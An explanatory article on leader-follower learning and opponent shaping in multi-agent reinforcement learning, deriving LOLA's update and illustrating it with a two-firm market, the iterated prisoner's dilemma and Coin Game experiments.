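# Leader-follower learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: optimising one agent through the learning of others

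## What does it mean for one learning agent to lead another?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In most methods, each agent learns as though the others' behaviour will stay the same. In leader-follower learning, at least one agent, the leader, instead chooses its behaviour by working out how other agents will learn in response. The agents whose learning it anticipates are its followers. The leader can be a participant, such as a firm in a market, or a designer outside the game who sets its taxes, rewards or rules.

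Economists have studied leaders of this kind since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm moves first and its rivals react. The version for learning programs is much newer. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, an agent whose update accounts for one anticipated learning step of the other agent. Later work with the same goal is called opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour to steer what other agents learn. "Opponent" here means any other agent, friendly or not.

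### Learning among learners

The usual formal setting is the Markov game, which Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) define for any number of agents in *Oracles & Followers*. At each step the game is in some state, and every agent receives an observation and picks an action. The joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions. The policy's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that specify the rule, such as five probabilities in a small game or the weights of a neural network in a large one. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so near rewards count for more than distant ones. With two agents, $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ is agent 1's expected return,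 which depends on both agents' parameters.

A naive learner improves its return by repeatedly taking a small step up the gradient, the direction in which its own parameters raise $V_1$ fastest:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here δ is the step size. Except in the smallest games, nobody can write $V_1$ down as a formula, so the agent has to estimate the gradient from play. In policy gradient methods, the agent plays a batch of episodes. For each action, it computes the change in parameters that would make that action more likely and weights the change by the return that followed. The agent needs no model of the environment, and over enough episodes the average of these weighted changes approaches the true gradient.

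The naive update holds $\theta_2$ fixed, so it treats the other learner as part of the environment. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) compares this to treating the other learner like a tree. Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this is correct while the other agents' policies stay frozen, but incorrect during a training run in which all the policies change at once. The environment is then non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state brings different results later in training because the other agents' policies have changed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that what is optimal for one agent also shifts with every improvement another makes.

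A toy case from Garrido-Merchán shows how naive learning can fail. One agent chooses a number *x* and earns *xy*, while the other chooses *y* and earns −*xy*. The only point where neither can earn more by changing its own number is *x* = *y* = 0. When two naive learners start at *x* = *y* = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, each responds to the value the other has just left, and their distance from that point grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps.

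Many games have several equilibria, and agents that each optimise their own reward often converge to one that is poor for everybody. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) identify this as the other main difficulty of decentralised learning, besides non-stationarity.

### Commitment and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that maximises an agent's return against a given policy of the other. If each agent's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither agent gains by changing alone. That definition treats the two agents alike. In a Stackelberg equilibrium they have different roles. The leader commits: it fixes its policy, lets the follower observe it, and keeps to it after the follower has reacted. The follower plays a best response, and the leader's policy is the one that pays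 best once that response is in place:

$$\max_{\theta_1} V_1\big(\theta_1,\theta_2^*(\theta_1)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_2^*(\theta_1)\in\arg\max_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Mathematicians call a problem of this shape, with one optimisation nested inside another, bilevel optimisation.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes illustrate commitment with two people who want to have dinner together. If they meet at restaurant A, the first person gets a happiness of 2 and the second gets 1. At restaurant B these payoffs are swapped, and if they eat apart, both get 0. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash definition doesn't favour either one. If the first person can commit to A before the second chooses, the second gets 1 by joining and 0 by eating alone, so meeting at A is the only Stackelberg equilibrium.

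The same thing happens in a market where two firms choose quantities that vary continuously, which is closer to how learning agents behave. Both firms make the same good at no cost. The first sells *x* units and the second *y*, at a price of 12 − *x* − *y* per unit, so their profits are *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) and *y*(12 − *x* − *y*).

Suppose that the firms choose at the same time. For a fixed *y*, the first firm's profit peaks where its derivative, 12 − 2*x* − *y*, is zero, which gives *x* = (12 − *y*)/2. By symmetry, the second firm's best response is *y* = (12 − *x*)/2. Only outputs of 4 and 4 satisfy both equations. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* that the strategies in such a game can be read as the parameters of two policies. If each firm then learns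 naively, climbing the gradient of its own profit in small steps, the outputs also settle at 4 and 4.

If the first firm instead leads by committing to an output *x*, the rival follows by producing (12 − *x*)/2. The leader's profit is then *x*(12 − *x*)/2, which is largest at *x* = 6. The follower produces 3, the price drops to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

The leader gains by accounting for the follower's reaction. When both firms produce 4 units, the derivative of the first firm's profit with respect to its own output is zero if the follower's output is held fixed, so a naive learner stops there. But the follower will withdraw half a unit for every unit the leader adds, and each unit withdrawn raises the price by 1 on the 4 units the leader sells. Including this reaction makes the full derivative 2, so the leader keeps expanding. Leader-follower learning methods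 find the reaction's contribution to the derivative, in various ways, when nobody can write the reaction down.

The leader has to keep its commitment, though. With the follower producing 3 units, the leader could earn 20.25 instead of 18 by cutting its output to 4.5. If it does, the follower responds by producing more, and successive adjustments return both firms to 4 units each.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, solve this market in general form, with production costs, and simulate it with noisy gradient learners. With their chosen costs and market size, naive learners converged to outputs of 30.67 and 33.67, while a leader and follower converged to 46 and 26. The leader's profit was a little over a tenth higher than under naive learning, and the follower's was about two fifths lower. Although the leader moves "first", it learns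 more slowly than the follower in their simulation. This is the usual arrangement, and the slow learner leads because it looks almost fixed to the fast one.

Fiez and colleagues cite a classical result that if the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader does at least as well in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium. The follower has no such guarantee. Being led can leave it better or worse off, and in the market it loses 7.

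When the follower has more than one best response, the leader's earnings can depend on how the follower breaks the tie. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which top always earns the leader 1 more than bottom: 2 against 1 if the follower goes left, and 4 against 3 if the follower goes right. The follower earns 1 for answering top with left or bottom with right, and 0 otherwise. Without commitment, the leader plays top, the follower goes left, and the leader earns 2. If the leader commits to playing top just under half the time, right becomes the follower's better answer and the leader earns almost 3.5. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent. Under one convention it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and the leader earns 3.5. Under the definition that Loftin and colleagues use, it breaks the tie against the leader, who earns 1.5. The best commitment is therefore difficult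 for a learner that moves in finite, noisy steps, because playing top slightly too often makes the follower switch to left. The leader also gains from committing only if the follower can observe the commitment, including the randomisation.

### The games in the experiments

Most experiments on leading and shaping use a small stock of games in which self-interested learning goes wrong. The most common is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players cooperate or defect, and receive these rewards, the row player's first:

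| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives the traditional reading of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs are years in prison. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. When the game repeats forever, it has infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative. Experimenters usually restrict the players to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average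 −1 each per round, and two constant defectors average −2. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners averaged −1.98 at the end of 50 training runs, even with exact gradients.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes note that tit-for-tat makes sense as a leader's commitment. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96. With that factor, and returns scaled so that a reward of −1 in every round gives a return of −1, constant defection against a committed tit-for-tat player returns −1.92. Alternating between defection and cooperation returns about −1.47, and steady cooperation returns −1. The follower's best response is therefore to cooperate, and here, unlike in the market, both sides do better than at the outcome that naive learners reach. Raw scores are not comparable between papers that use different rewards. For example, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent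 Shaping in General-Sum Games*, give each player 3 for mutual cooperation, and give the defector 5 and the cooperator 0 when only one player defects.

Coin Game puts the same dilemma on a grid, where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. A red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins that appear one at a time in random places. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When both agents pick up coins of either colour, half the coins take 2 points from the other agent, so the expected score is zero for both. Here the policies are neural networks with a memory, and nobody can calculate the return exactly.

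*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, a game that requires a division of labour. An agent that leaves through a door earns 10 and ends the game, but the door opens only while a set number of other agents hold a lever, and an agent loses 1 by moving to the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. No agent has an incentive to go to the lever, and naive learners never reach a positive total. A side payment would solve the two-player version. If the agent that leaves gives 2 to the agent at the lever, the first ends up with 8 and the second with 1.

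Cleanup is a similar but larger problem, played on a map with a river and an orchard. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing when the waste is above a threshold. Each episode begins with the waste above that threshold. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but only while standing at the river, away from the apples, so its cleaning benefits the agents that stay in the orchard to harvest.

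### How the methods differ

Most of the methods differ in what the leader controls, how much of the follower's learning it anticipates, and how it finds out what effect it has.

A leader most often influences other agents through its own policy, as with the firm's output or a tit-for-tat strategy. It can also change their rewards. In work by Yang and colleagues, each agent learns an incentive function that rewards other agents for their actions, and *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies incentive design to Escape Room, Cleanup and a simulated economy with trade and taxes. In work by Lee and colleagues, the leader controls its own update rule. A network trained beforehand uses the leader's recent experience to determine how the leader's policy should change after each match.

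LOLA anticipates one follower update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this among the method's main limitations because it leaves out effects that take longer to appear. A leader can instead anticipate several updates, or all of them up to the follower's best response. Garrido-Merchán treats the one-step version as a truncation of the full response. On this view, LOLA and the Stackelberg methods can be compared by how many follower updates the leader anticipates.

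The last choice, how to obtain the effect, largely determines what the leader has to know. Differentiating through the follower's update means writing the update as a formula and computing how it changes with the leader's parameters. As Lee and colleagues point out, this requires information such as the follower's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. Implicit differentiation skips the individual updates. It uses the fact that the follower's own gradient is zero at a best response to derive how that response must shift when the leader's parameters change, but the leader needs second derivatives of the follower's payoff. A leader that learns by trial and error needs none of this information, but it takes more time. In the method of Loftin and colleagues, the leader shifts its strategy slightly, holds the new one long enough for the follower to adapt, and observes its own payoff. Model-Free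 Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the subject of the Cooperative AI Foundation article, also learns by trial and error, in a meta-game where each step is a whole episode of the original game and the other agent updates its policy between steps.

| Work | Leader controls | Follower learning anticipated | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | its policy | one step | differentiation |
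| Yang and colleagues | others' rewards | one step | differentiation |
| Fiez and colleagues | its policy | all | implicit differentiation |
| Loftin and colleagues | its policy | all, by waiting | trial and error |
| M-FOS | its policy | several steps | trial and error |
| Lee and colleagues | its update rule | several steps (100 in training) | trial and error |

### Followers in transit and followers at rest

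Gerstgrasser and Parkes argue that opponent shaping and Stackelberg methods anticipate different amounts of learning because their goals differ, rather than because of limits on computation. Opponent shaping deliberately lets the other agents learn only a little between the leader's updates, so that the leader can predict and exploit their learning while it is going on. Stackelberg methods look for a strategy that is still good after the other agents have adapted without limit.

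The aims lead to different behaviour in the two-firm market. A Stackelberg leader produces 6 throughout. It accepts a profit of only 12 at the start, while the follower still produces 4, and it forgoes the 20.25 it could earn by cutting output once the follower has come down to 3. A leader that exploits learning in progress has reason to cut its output to 4.5 at that point, collect the higher profit while the follower lags behind, and expand again later. How much this earns depends entirely on how slowly the follower reacts. If the follower reacts at once, the cut brings 16.875, less than the 18 the leader would earn by staying at 6.

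Experiments with M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma suggest both effects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, naive learners that faced it scored below −2 per round. A player can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting, so these learners lost points because they updated too slowly. M-FOS then played an opponent that could observe its next policy and take enough gradient steps to find a nearly optimal reply. It still averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation, so this part of its advantage did not depend on the opponent updating too slowly.

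The right aim depends on how long the followers will be subject to the leader's choice. A tax schedule or a security patrol has to work against people who have had time to adjust, and a designer who tunes it against half-trained followers may be optimising for behaviour that will soon disappear. Gerstgrasser and Parkes give two conditions that guard against this. The followers must reach a best response to every policy the leader tries, and the leader's score must count only play against that best response. They note that several well-known systems for learning taxes and other rules break one of these conditions, either because training stops before the followers have converged or because the leader collects reward while the followers are still learning. Those systems may still find good policies, but they are not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium.

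## How does an agent differentiate through another agent's learning step?

In LOLA, the leader anticipates a single update by the follower. It maximises the return it will get after that update, treating the update as a function of its own parameters. In small games, the whole gradient takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

### The objective and its gradient

A naive learner climbs $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA learner climbs its return at the follower's next parameters:

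$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\quad\text{where}\quad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step a naive follower would take, and η, the look-ahead rate, is the step size the leader assumes the follower uses. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) notes that this rate may differ from the follower's real step size.

The leader's parameters enter this objective in two ways. They determine how the leader plays, as they do for any agent, and they affect the follower's learning step $\Delta\theta_2$, because the direction in which the follower can improve depends on what the leader does.

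Foerster and colleagues simplify the objective with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The leader's return after the follower's learning step is approximately its present return plus the sum of the changes in the follower's parameters, each multiplied by the rate at which the leader's return changes with that parameter. The error shrinks with the square of the step size η, so the approximation is good for small steps.

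Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to $\theta_1$ gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{prediction term}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

The symbol $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}$ stands for a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each leader parameter and a column for each follower parameter. The prediction term corrects the naive gradient to account for the follower's next step. The shaping term has two factors, which OpenAI explains using a leader, Alice, and a follower, Bob. The vector $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how Alice's return changes when Bob's policy changes. The matrix $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how Bob's learning step changes when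 Alice's policy changes. Their product is the direction in which Alice should move to make Bob's next step better for her.

Foerster and colleagues dropped the prediction term. When they differentiated the expansion, they treated $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ as if it did not depend on $\theta_1$, because they wanted the method to concentrate on steering the follower's learning. They left the effect of including this dependence to future work. Their update is therefore

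$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restores the prediction term, and its more stable successor to LOLA depends on that term.

It is also possible to skip the Taylor expansion and differentiate the original objective directly. Writing $\theta_2'$ for $\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2$, the gradient is then

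$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2')+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2')$$

Both derivatives of the leader's return are now taken at the follower's anticipated parameters instead of its present ones, which automatically includes the effect of the prediction term. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents LOLA in this form. This form is also easier to program because the software can carry out the follower's step, compute the leader's return afterwards, and use automatic differentiation through both to get the gradient with respect to $\theta_1$.

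The word "exact" is used in two senses here. Willi and colleagues call the version without the expansion "exact LOLA". Foerster and colleagues use "exact" for agents that keep the expansion but calculate their derivatives from a formula rather than estimating them from play.

### One anticipated step in the two-firm market

The market with two firms shows what the shaping term does and how much depends on η. The leader earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) and the follower earns *y*(12 − *x* − *y*). The pieces of the gradient are:

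- the leader's naive gradient, 12 − 2*x* − *y*
- the value to the leader of one more unit from the follower, −*x*
- the change in the follower's gradient for each unit the leader adds, −1

The shaping term is η times the product of the last two, or η*x*. It is always positive, so it pushes the leader to produce more.

Suppose both firms start at 4 units, where naive learners stop. The naive gradient is zero, but the shaping term is 4η, and the leader expands. As it does, the follower cuts back. The follower is at rest when its own gradient is zero, at *y* = (12 − *x*)/2. Putting this into the leader's gradient and setting the total to zero gives

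$$6-1.5x+\eta x=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{6}{1.5-\eta}$$

| Look-ahead rate η | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At η = 0.5 the leader reaches the Stackelberg output, although it looks only one step ahead. This works because a gradient step of that size happens to take this follower to its best response from any starting point, since *y* + 0.5(12 − *x* − 2*y*) equals (12 − *x*)/2. With a smaller η the leader underestimates how much the follower will cut its output, and it gets only part of the gain. With a larger η it overestimates the cut. At 0.75 the leader earns 16, the same as it would without leading, so leading only reduces the follower's profit, from 16 to 4. At 1 the leader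 produces so much that the price drops to zero.

All the versions of LOLA above share these resting points. The leader's profit is linear in *y*, so the Taylor expansion is exact, and the prediction term is zero once the follower has stopped moving.

*Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, by Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, describes agents of this kind as forming conjectures about how others learn and react. In the market, the leader conjectures that the follower withdraws η units for each unit the leader adds. The follower actually withdraws half a unit once it has adjusted. The update never compares the conjecture with what the follower does, so a leader with η = 0.75 stays at 8 units however long it plays.

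Knowing the follower's real step size doesn't solve this. If the follower learns in steps of 0.01 and the leader sets η to 0.01, the leader settles at about 4.03 units and earns 16.05, which captures only a small fraction of the available gain. It predicts the follower's next step perfectly, but most of the follower's reaction comes in later steps. In practice η has to be tuned, and it acts more as a setting for how strongly the leader shapes the follower than as an estimate of the follower's learning rate.

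### Prediction without shaping

Anticipating another agent's update predates LOLA. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) proposed that an agent should forecast the other's next strategy and compute its own gradient against that forecast. The forecast is the same naive step that LOLA uses, but the agent treats it as a constant, so the agent's gradient contains the naive gradient and the prediction term without the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues call this rule LookAhead and show that it is LOLA with the derivative blocked from flowing through $\Delta\theta_2$. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) also distinguishes anticipating the other agent's step from moving to where that step will be more favourable.

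Prediction alone fixes some failures of naive learning. In the toy game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy*, naive learners drift away from the equilibrium. With the same starting point and step size, agents that each respond to where the other will be after a step of 0.1 move closer to it, reducing their distance from 0.707 to 0.551 in fifty steps. Zhang and Lesser proved that in two-player, two-action games, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if one player forecasts over a short enough distance and the other either does the same or follows its plain gradient. They also warn that forecasting too far ahead can lead the players to a point that isn't an equilibrium.

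In the *xy* game the shaping term equals the prediction term, so LOLA with η = 0.1 would take exactly the same steps. The two terms differ in the two-firm market, where the prediction term disappears once the follower stops changing its output. A leader that only predicts therefore settles at 4 units, like a naive learner. It gains nothing from leading because it ignores how the follower reacts to the leader's output.

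Convergence to a Nash equilibrium isn't always desirable either. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, Zhang and Lesser's guarantee means that their learners converge to mutual defection. In the iterated game, Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defect, whereas agents with a shaping term learn tit-for-tat. This is good evidence that the shaping term causes the cooperation, since LookAhead and their version of LOLA differ only in that term.

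### Why shaping can produce reciprocity

A selfish agent that shapes its partner's learning can end up cooperating, even with no stated preference for cooperation. A simplified version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma shows why.

The rewards in the game have a simple structure. Each player starts a round at −2, gives up 1 by cooperating, and receives 2 if the other player cooperates. Let the follower cooperate with the same probability *c* in every round. The leader cooperates with probability *p* after the follower has cooperated and with probability *q* after it has defected. Ignoring the first round and discounting, the leader cooperates in a fraction *m* = *pc* + *q*(1 − *c*) of rounds, and the average returns are

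$$V_1=-2-m+2c,\qquad V_2=-2-c+2m$$

The follower's gradient with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *q*) − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if doing so raises the leader's probability of cooperating by more than one half. The leader's naive gradients are −*c* for *p* and −(1 − *c*) for *q*. Neither is ever positive, so a naive leader learns to defect whatever the follower has done. Forecasting the follower's next *c* doesn't change the signs of these gradients.

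The shaping term does. One more unit of *c* is worth 2 − (*p* − *q*) to the leader. Raising *p* increases the follower's gradient at a rate of 2, and raising *q* lowers it at the same rate. The LOLA gradients are therefore

$$\text{for }p:\ -c+2\eta\,(2-p+q)\qquad\quad\text{for }q:\ -(1-c)-2\eta\,(2-p+q)$$

When all three probabilities start at one half and η is 0.6, the leader's gradient is 1.9 for *p* and −2.9 for *q*. The leader therefore becomes more likely to return cooperation and much less likely to forgive defection. At this stage the follower's gradient is −1, so it is still learning to defect. Once *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half, the follower's gradient turns positive and it learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

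The value of η then determines whether the leader cooperates fully. If the follower always cooperates and *q* has reached zero, the leader's gradient for *p* is 2η(2 − *p*) − 1. With η = 0.6 the gradient stays positive up to *p* = 1, so the leader ends up playing tit-for-tat and both players average −1. With η = 0.4 the gradient reaches zero at *p* = 0.75. The leader then cooperates three quarters of the time and averages −0.75, while the follower averages −1.5 but would still do worse by defecting. Shaping makes the leader's behaviour conditional on the follower's, but it doesn't guarantee an equal split.

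Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, give a more general account. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turns out than the agent's average from the same state. They derive a shaping term that changes the probability of the leader's current action in proportion to

$$\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)\,A^2_t$$

where $A^1_k$ is the leader's own advantage at an earlier step *k* and $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage now. If things have recently gone well for the leader, the sum is positive, and the leader becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the other agent. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative, and actions that benefit the other agent become less likely. In the prisoner's dilemma this is close to a description of tit-for-tat, and agents that Duque and colleagues trained with the rule did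 learn a policy resembling it, averaged over ten runs.

Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's update can be rewritten as a policy gradient with products of the two agents' advantages in its shaping term. The proof relies on a strong assumption about how the follower's policy is parametrised, which an ordinary neural network won't satisfy, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for every case. Their rule has the practical advantage of not requiring the follower's update to be simulated. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being exploited, on the grounds that it needs less computation and has worked in complex environments.

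### Estimating the update from play

In the market and the simplified dilemma, the derivatives follow from a formula, but in most games the leader has to estimate them from episodes. The naive gradient is an ordinary policy gradient. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ is one too, except that it weights changes in the follower's action probabilities by the leader's rewards. The leader also needs the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which is not an ordinary policy gradient.

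Foerster and colleagues obtain it from the way an episode's probability breaks down. That probability is a product of the leader's action probabilities, the follower's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ affects only the leader's factors, and differentiating with respect to $\theta_2$ affects only the follower's. The result is

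$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(u^1_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_2(u^2_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\top}\right]$$

Here $r^2_t$ is the follower's reward at step *t*, $u^1_l$ and $u^2_l$ are the two agents' actions at step *l*, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their policies. Each bracket adds up the parameter changes that would have made one agent's actions up to step *t* more likely. Later actions don't appear because they can't affect the reward at *t*.

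Suppose the follower cooperates in one round, the leader cooperates in the next, and the follower's reward is high. This episode is evidence that making the leader's reply more likely would strengthen the follower's incentive to cooperate. The evidence is weak because the high reward may have had another cause, but the average over many episodes approaches the true matrix.

The leader doesn't have to store that matrix, which would have 100 million entries for two networks of 10,000 weights each. It can first take the dot product of $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ and the follower's bracket, which gives one number for each step, and then multiply its own bracket by that number.

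But the estimates are noisy, so Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes and subtracted a learned baseline from the returns. OpenAI acknowledges that the large batches and complete episodes make the method require a lot of memory and computation. A later estimator, DiCE, obtains the same kind of derivatives through automatic differentiation.

To use the formula, the leader needs the follower's actions and rewards, as well as the follower's parameters to compute the gradient of $\log\pi_2$. In a simulation, the experimenter can pass these to the leader, but a real competitor is unlikely to disclose them.

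### Fitting a model of the follower

To do without the follower's parameters, Foerster and colleagues let the leader estimate them from observed behaviour. The leader chooses the parameters under which the follower's recorded actions would have been most likely:

$$\hat\theta_2=\arg\max_{\theta_2}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta_2}(u^2_t\mid s_t)$$

The leader then uses the estimate $\hat\theta_2$ in place of $\theta_2$ throughout the update. For a memory-one policy in the prisoner's dilemma, the leader can compute this estimate by counting how often the follower cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. If the follower cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that came after mutual cooperation, its estimated probability of cooperating in that situation is 0.75. Old observations become misleading as the follower keeps learning, so the leader refits the model to the most recent ones.

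Modelling the follower is harder with neural networks, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A fitted model can therefore match the follower's current actions closely but respond differently to a gradient step, and LOLA needs that response to be accurate. Foerster and colleagues report that modelling adds noise and systematic error to the leader's gradient.

A leader that models the follower's policy doesn't need the follower's true parameters, but it still assumes that the follower learns by naive gradient steps, and it still needs the follower's rewards. Lee and colleagues therefore gave LOLA with opponent modelling both players' payoff matrices when they entered it in a tournament.

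### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies. Together, two such policies determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other in the next round. Collecting these probabilities in a matrix *P* gives a formula for the return,

$$V_1=p_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r_1$$

where $p_0$ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, $r_1$ holds agent 1's reward for each outcome, and *I* is the identity matrix. The agents could therefore use true derivatives. In a second set of runs, they estimated their gradients from sampled episodes. In both sets the researchers paired naive learners with each other and LOLA learners with each other, and recorded the results at the end of 50 training runs.

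| Pair | Gradients | Probability of tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | from the formula | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | from the formula | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Two naive learners | from episodes | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | from episodes | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The LOLA pairs earned close to −1, the reward for full cooperation. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that the researchers were surprised to see tit-for-tat appear, since nothing in the method specifies it. The 20.8% for naive learners doesn't mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated, because if that many had cooperated throughout while the others defected, the average reward would have been about −1.8. Lee and colleagues reproduced the main result using derivatives from the formula, obtaining −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs.

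In these runs both agents were leaders, but each treated the other as a naive follower. This mistake did no visible harm in the prisoner's dilemma, although it can in other games. To test whether a more accurate assumption would help, Foerster and colleagues introduced a second-order LOLA learner, which assumes that its partner is an ordinary LOLA learner. Anticipating that partner's step requires third derivatives. They then paired the different learners. Each cell gives the row learner's average reward, followed by the column learner's.

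| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. The naive partner also gains when it faces LOLA, but less than the LOLA agent does, much as in the simplified dilemma with η = 0.4.

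A second-order learner does worse than a first-order LOLA learner. Against LOLA it gets −1.17, where a first-order learner would get −1.04, even though the second-order learner's assumption about its partner is now correct. Against a naive learner it gets −1.46, compared with −1.28 for first-order LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA would not set off an arms race of ever higher orders. The evidence covers only one game and one family of gradient-based rules, and they pointed out that an adversary searching more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA.

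Foerster and colleagues also tested matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. With derivatives from the formula, LOLA pairs reached this equilibrium with a probability of 98.8%, while naive pairs never did and kept swinging between nearly fixed strategies that an opponent could exploit. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner avoids exploiting its opponent's current mistake because doing so would leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next update. In a round-robin tournament against older multi-agent learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

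In Coin Game, the test with neural networks, the policies were recurrent networks that received the grid as an image, and all gradients were estimated from sampled episodes. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters learned to pick up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to model each other instead, the share was about 60% and learning was less stable. Indiscriminate collection already gives 50%, so LOLA's improvement was about two thirds smaller with opponent modelling.

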